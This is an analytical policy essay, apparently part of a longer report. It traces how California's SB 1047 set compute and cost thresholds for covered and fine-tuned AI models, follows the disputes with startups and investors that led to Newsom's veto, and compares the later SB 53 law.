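The 20 June version of the bill replaced the 25 percent threshold for fine-tuning compute with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are equal for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For one trained with 10^27, 25 percent would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations, whereas the fixed threshold is only 3 percent of the original compute. The new rule therefore shifted responsibility for very large models to the fine-tuner after much less fine-tuning, and it could be applied without knowing how much compute the original model had taken.

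The committee that introduced this figure doubted that it was low enough. The original developer would remain responsible for its model through fine-tuning equal to almost a third of the threshold compute, and the committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee safety over such a range. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. This comparison overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a change in behaviour is not necessarily a new dangerous capability. But a model's refusal to help with weapons is also behaviour, and a small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to remove it.

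In August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million, so that a fine-tuned model became a covered model in its own right only above the larger of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million / *p*. At Clark's H100 price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the minimum would have made no difference until the price of 10^26 operations fell to about $33 million. The minimum was valuable to small developers because it was permanent. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that no agency could change it, and that a person had to do the whole amount of fine-tuning to become responsible, so earlier work by others on an open model did not count.

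The August drafting left a flaw in the final text. Under its definition of a derivative, the original developer stayed responsible for copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and Mowshowitz assumed in his guide that the original developer remained responsible for low-cost fine-tuning. A court would probably have agreed, since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes.

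## How Wiener presented the change to startups, and how critics answered

Wiener told startups from the beginning that he did not mean to regulate them. Until June 2024, that assurance relied on an estimate of what powerful models cost to train. The June amendment made training cost a condition in the bill itself, with a floor of $100 million.

### From an estimate to a legal condition

In the February press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill's duties would not apply to startups "developing less potent models" and that the bill created "no new obligations for startups". The first claim was accurate. The second was true only as long as no startup trained a model that could match one above the compute threshold, because the similar-performance clause had no exception for small companies. The release also quoted Eric Ries, a co-founder of Answer.AI, who wanted "massive labs"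 to take precautions without burdening smaller companies.

On 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener published *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the wording could burden small developers and academic researchers, and he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models. He was also more careful than before, now writing that the bill would not apply to "the vast majority" of startups. He described the covered models as "today costing over $100 million", a figure that was not yet a threshold in the bill, and explained in brackets that he meant models trained with 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities".

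Wiener held a town hall for the AI community on 30 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that he announced there that a covered model would have to cost at least $100 million to train as well as pass the compute threshold. He added that he did not want to cover people making smaller models. Ari Kagan, who was working with him on the bill, said that the definition was aimed at "an extraordinarily small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The amended bill appeared on 5 June.

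Wiener gave his reasons on 1 July in a letter to two of the bill's most vocal opponents, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he wrote that his commitment to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups" had already motivated several amendments, including the $100 million requirement. He also told the firms that startups "aren't covered by the bill". He repeated this in August to Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who had criticised the bill, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

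This claim was stronger than the one he had made in May, and slightly overstated. The June definition depended on a model's compute and what that compute cost, regardless of the company's age, size or revenue. A two-year-old startup that spent $150 million on a single run above 10^26 operations would therefore have been subject to every duty in the bill. Wiener was using "startup" to mean a company that could not afford such a run, which described nearly all startups in 2024.

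### Conviction and pressure

The dates partly support Wiener's account. He said in February that he intended to spare startups, conceded in May that the wording might not do so, and changed it within weeks. But he also wanted to catch powerful models that needed less compute, which was the purpose of the similar-performance clause, and a startup might well build one. For four months the text gave catching such models priority over sparing startups. Wiener reversed that order only after startups had begun to campaign against the bill.

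Bloomberg Law reported on 7 June that Wiener was "responding to the pressure". Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, but startups had become vocal only in the previous month. Governor Newsom had recently signalled that he would veto any bill that overregulated AI. Wiener also represented San Francisco, and Bay Area companies had raised more than $27 billion for AI the year before, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups. He would have had good reason to make the change even without any concern for small companies. He probably acted out of both that concern and political pressure, and it is impossible to tell from his letters which mattered more.

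Wiener and his startup critics each criticized how the other had handled their discussions. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that he and others had dealt with Wiener's office early on, then went public because they felt it was not taking their concerns seriously. Wiener complained in July that he had approached Y Combinator in 2023 and was still waiting for detailed proposals. A few days after sending his letter, he told Fortune (2024) that he had not realized "how toxic the division is".

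In his July letter, Wiener presented the cost floor as a way to keep the bill on "only the largest and most powerful models", and did not mention that he had also deleted the similar-performance clause. After the June amendment, the bill no longer necessarily covered the most powerful models, because one that cost less than $100 million to train was exempt even if it was as dangerous as a covered model. Wiener told startups that they were safe from the law, but not about this gap, which had dismayed Mowshowitz.

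### Y Combinator and the 10^26 threshold

Y Combinator's letter, signed by over 140 technology companies, came out in June, after the cost floor was in the bill. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the signatories appreciated the amendments but said their "core concerns" remained. One was the compute threshold. They argued that AI was still developing and that a fixed number of operations might not reflect the capabilities or risks of future models.

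Wiener replied that he understood the concern. He argued that the threshold was a clear way to exclude models that evidence suggested were safe, since no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations and developers had tested the existing ones for highly hazardous capabilities. Starting in 2027, the state could also change the threshold.

That is a good defence of the threshold as it stood in 2024, but it doesn't answer the objection about later models. Until early June the bill partly addressed that objection, because the similar-performance clause compared models by what they could do. The June amendment, which was meant to help startups, replaced that clause and so worsened the problem Y Combinator was now objecting to.

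Wiener had the stronger argument in another exchange. Y Combinator suggested that courts could apply the bill to ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. The bill's definition of an AI model was broad enough to raise the question, but the bill imposed duties on a developer only if the program also met both the compute and cost thresholds.

### Andreessen Horowitz's reply

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered Wiener on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, which argued that the bill would affect startups despite the cost floor. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so it knew the business well and had money at stake.

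It called the $100 million figure "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely had higher training costs. It said many of them, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the floor counted only the cost of computing power for one model, and investors' money also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and other models. If a startup raised $150 million and spent it all on computing power for three models at $50 million each, none would reach the cost floor. At Clark's price of $69.4 million for 10^26 operations, each model would use about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is also below the compute threshold.

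The firm's own figures are also evidence against the claim that early-stage startups were routinely training models above 10^26 operations. It knew of only three models that had probably used more than 3 × 10^25: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these came from an early-stage startup.

Andreessen Horowitz used the three models to argue that the definition was already close to covering many more models, but the firm confused two thresholds. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, while a new model had to exceed 10^26. All three models had been trained from scratch, so the lower threshold did not apply to them.

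The firm's argument about fine-tuning itself was stronger. Wiener had written that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, and the firm correctly replied that a fine-tuned model could be covered whatever it cost. The text that the Assembly privacy committee had approved in June set a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. In practice, the threshold was high enough to exclude small companies at first.

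Andreessen Horowitz went much further, claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It pointed out that the term "covered model derivative" had no minimum, so even a copy with small changes counted. That was true, but the bill's duties fell on developers, which the June text defined as those who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one with enough computing power. A startup that connected a covered model to its own software, or fine-tuned it lightly, was not a developer, and the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy. The claim would have been more plausible a few weeks earlier, when the bill defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, although even that version excluded end users and companies building applications on other people's models.

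### Would the law have grown to cover startups?

The firm's forecast deserves more attention than its reading of the July text. The firm cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. It also cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It concluded from these trends that the bill would soon cover many startups, and compared the bill to the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted the sale of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone.

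The comparison fits a threshold that counts only operations, but not the June definition for new models, because cheaper chips let a company do more computing without reaching $100 million. Growth in training compute would have brought more models under the bill, but they would have been expensive ones. If training runs started at 5 × 10^25 operations and grew 4.1 times a year, they would reach about 2 × 10^26 after one year and 8.4 × 10^26 after two. At Clark's price, those runs would cost $142 million and $583 million, or somewhat less as prices fell.

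The firm was right about fine-tuning. Without a minimum cost, the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have worked just like the old export controls. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of fine-tuning at the threshold would fall from about $21 million at Clark's price to $10.4 million after two years and $5.2 million after four.

It also warned that the Frontier Model Division could widen the law from 2027 without any "requirements or guardrails". The June text required the division to base any new threshold on technical evidence and accepted standards, and barred it from changing the $100 million floor. But the division could lower the fine-tuning threshold, for which the bill set no minimum dollar cost. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have made a startup responsible for a covered model after about $700,000 of fine-tuning.

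Wiener's August amendments closed this gap with the permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund credited the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, without naming Andreessen Horowitz. The amendments addressed two other complaints from startups by removing the duty to publish uniform prices and the penalty of perjury, which Andreessen Horowitz had said would force small companies to hire expensive lawyers.

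The firm also claimed that every developer would have to build in a shutdown capability, because nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. This would have been fair criticism of the similar-performance clause, but under the June text only a company planning a training run close to the thresholds could have been unsure.

### Objections that the cost floor could not answer

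A startup can depend on a covered model without training one. Bloomberg Law reported that many small companies build their products on open models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that opponents feared companies like Meta would stop releasing such models to reduce their liability. Andreessen Horowitz said that if a court ordered a developer to shut a model down, every business relying on it could lose access. A cost floor could not address these concerns, because they were about the expensive models that would still be covered.

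This argument was stronger than the claim that startups would owe the duties themselves, but its weight depends on which models companies would have withheld. The law would have worked as intended if a developer withheld a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, but if the developer withheld a harmless model out of legal caution, startups would have lost something for no gain in safety. Wiener could reply that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession, but the developer still had to judge before release whether the model posed an unreasonable risk.

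Trade associations also kept up their opposition. After the June amendment, the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly privacy committee that it was still worried about startups and that the bill should regulate high-risk uses instead of the technology itself. On 27 August, in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a coalition accepted that the bill's supporters had made amendments in good faith, but thought no such amendment could fix a law on model development. The National Venture Capital Association was still asking for a veto on 12 September, in a letter to the governor (NVCA, 2024). For opponents who rejected any regulation of model development, it made little difference whether the threshold was $100 million or $1 billion.

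### The veto message

Startups had complained that the bill covered models that were too small, but Newsom's published reason for vetoing it was closer to the opposite. In his message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, while applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large one.

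The June amendment had made the bill more open to the first of these criticisms. The word "expensive" would not have fit the April text, which also covered cheap models if their general performance was high enough. Restoring the similar-performance clause would still not have satisfied Newsom, because a specialised model can be dangerous and do badly on general benchmarks. A law that reached such models would also have had to cover small companies, and he did not explain how it could do so without "curtailing the very innovation" he wanted to protect.

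In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz singled out the passage about smaller models. He thought it was madness to let companies develop dangerous systems without precautions and then regulate how they are used, since nobody could enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems. His argument is strongest for models anyone can download, and weaker for those a company runs on its own computers, because the company can refuse requests and close accounts.

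### SB 53 and the revenue test

A year later California adopted a different way to spare startups in Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which drew on the report of a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047. They would have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but they would not have to meet a prescribed safety standard or be able to shut a model down.

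The draft of 8 July 2025 had no cost floor and applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. In its analysis for a 16 July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that a "large developer" should also need annual revenue of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Wiener had the same concern the year before, when the $100 million threshold applied to a model's training cost rather than a company's revenue.

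The final law raised the figure to $500 million. Any developer that passes the compute threshold must publish basic information about its new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. The table compares the law with SB 1047 for three hypothetical developers.

| Developer's annual revenue | Its largest model | SB 1047 from June 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
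|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | All duties | Basic duties |
| $5 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $80 million | No duties | All duties |
| $20 million | 2 × 10^25 operations, $15 million | No duties | No duties |

Revenue is easier to establish than the market price of a training run, because it is already in a company's accounts. It is also closer to what people usually mean by a startup. But it is a worse guide to danger, since a laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a billion-dollar model and have only the basic duties. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will pass 10^26 operations and take on those duties. The cost floor in SB 1047 would have prevented this.

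The third developer escapes both laws, even if its model performs as well as the others. Under the July draft of SB 53, if the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the leading companies, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing with it. Extending the law to those developers still required new legislation. Any update to the definition also had to aim for tests that were simple, that a developer could apply before training, and that outsiders could verify, and the similar-performance clause would have met none of these criteria.

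Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. The law has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In November 2026, California was still deciding how to implement its law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as leaving companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims.
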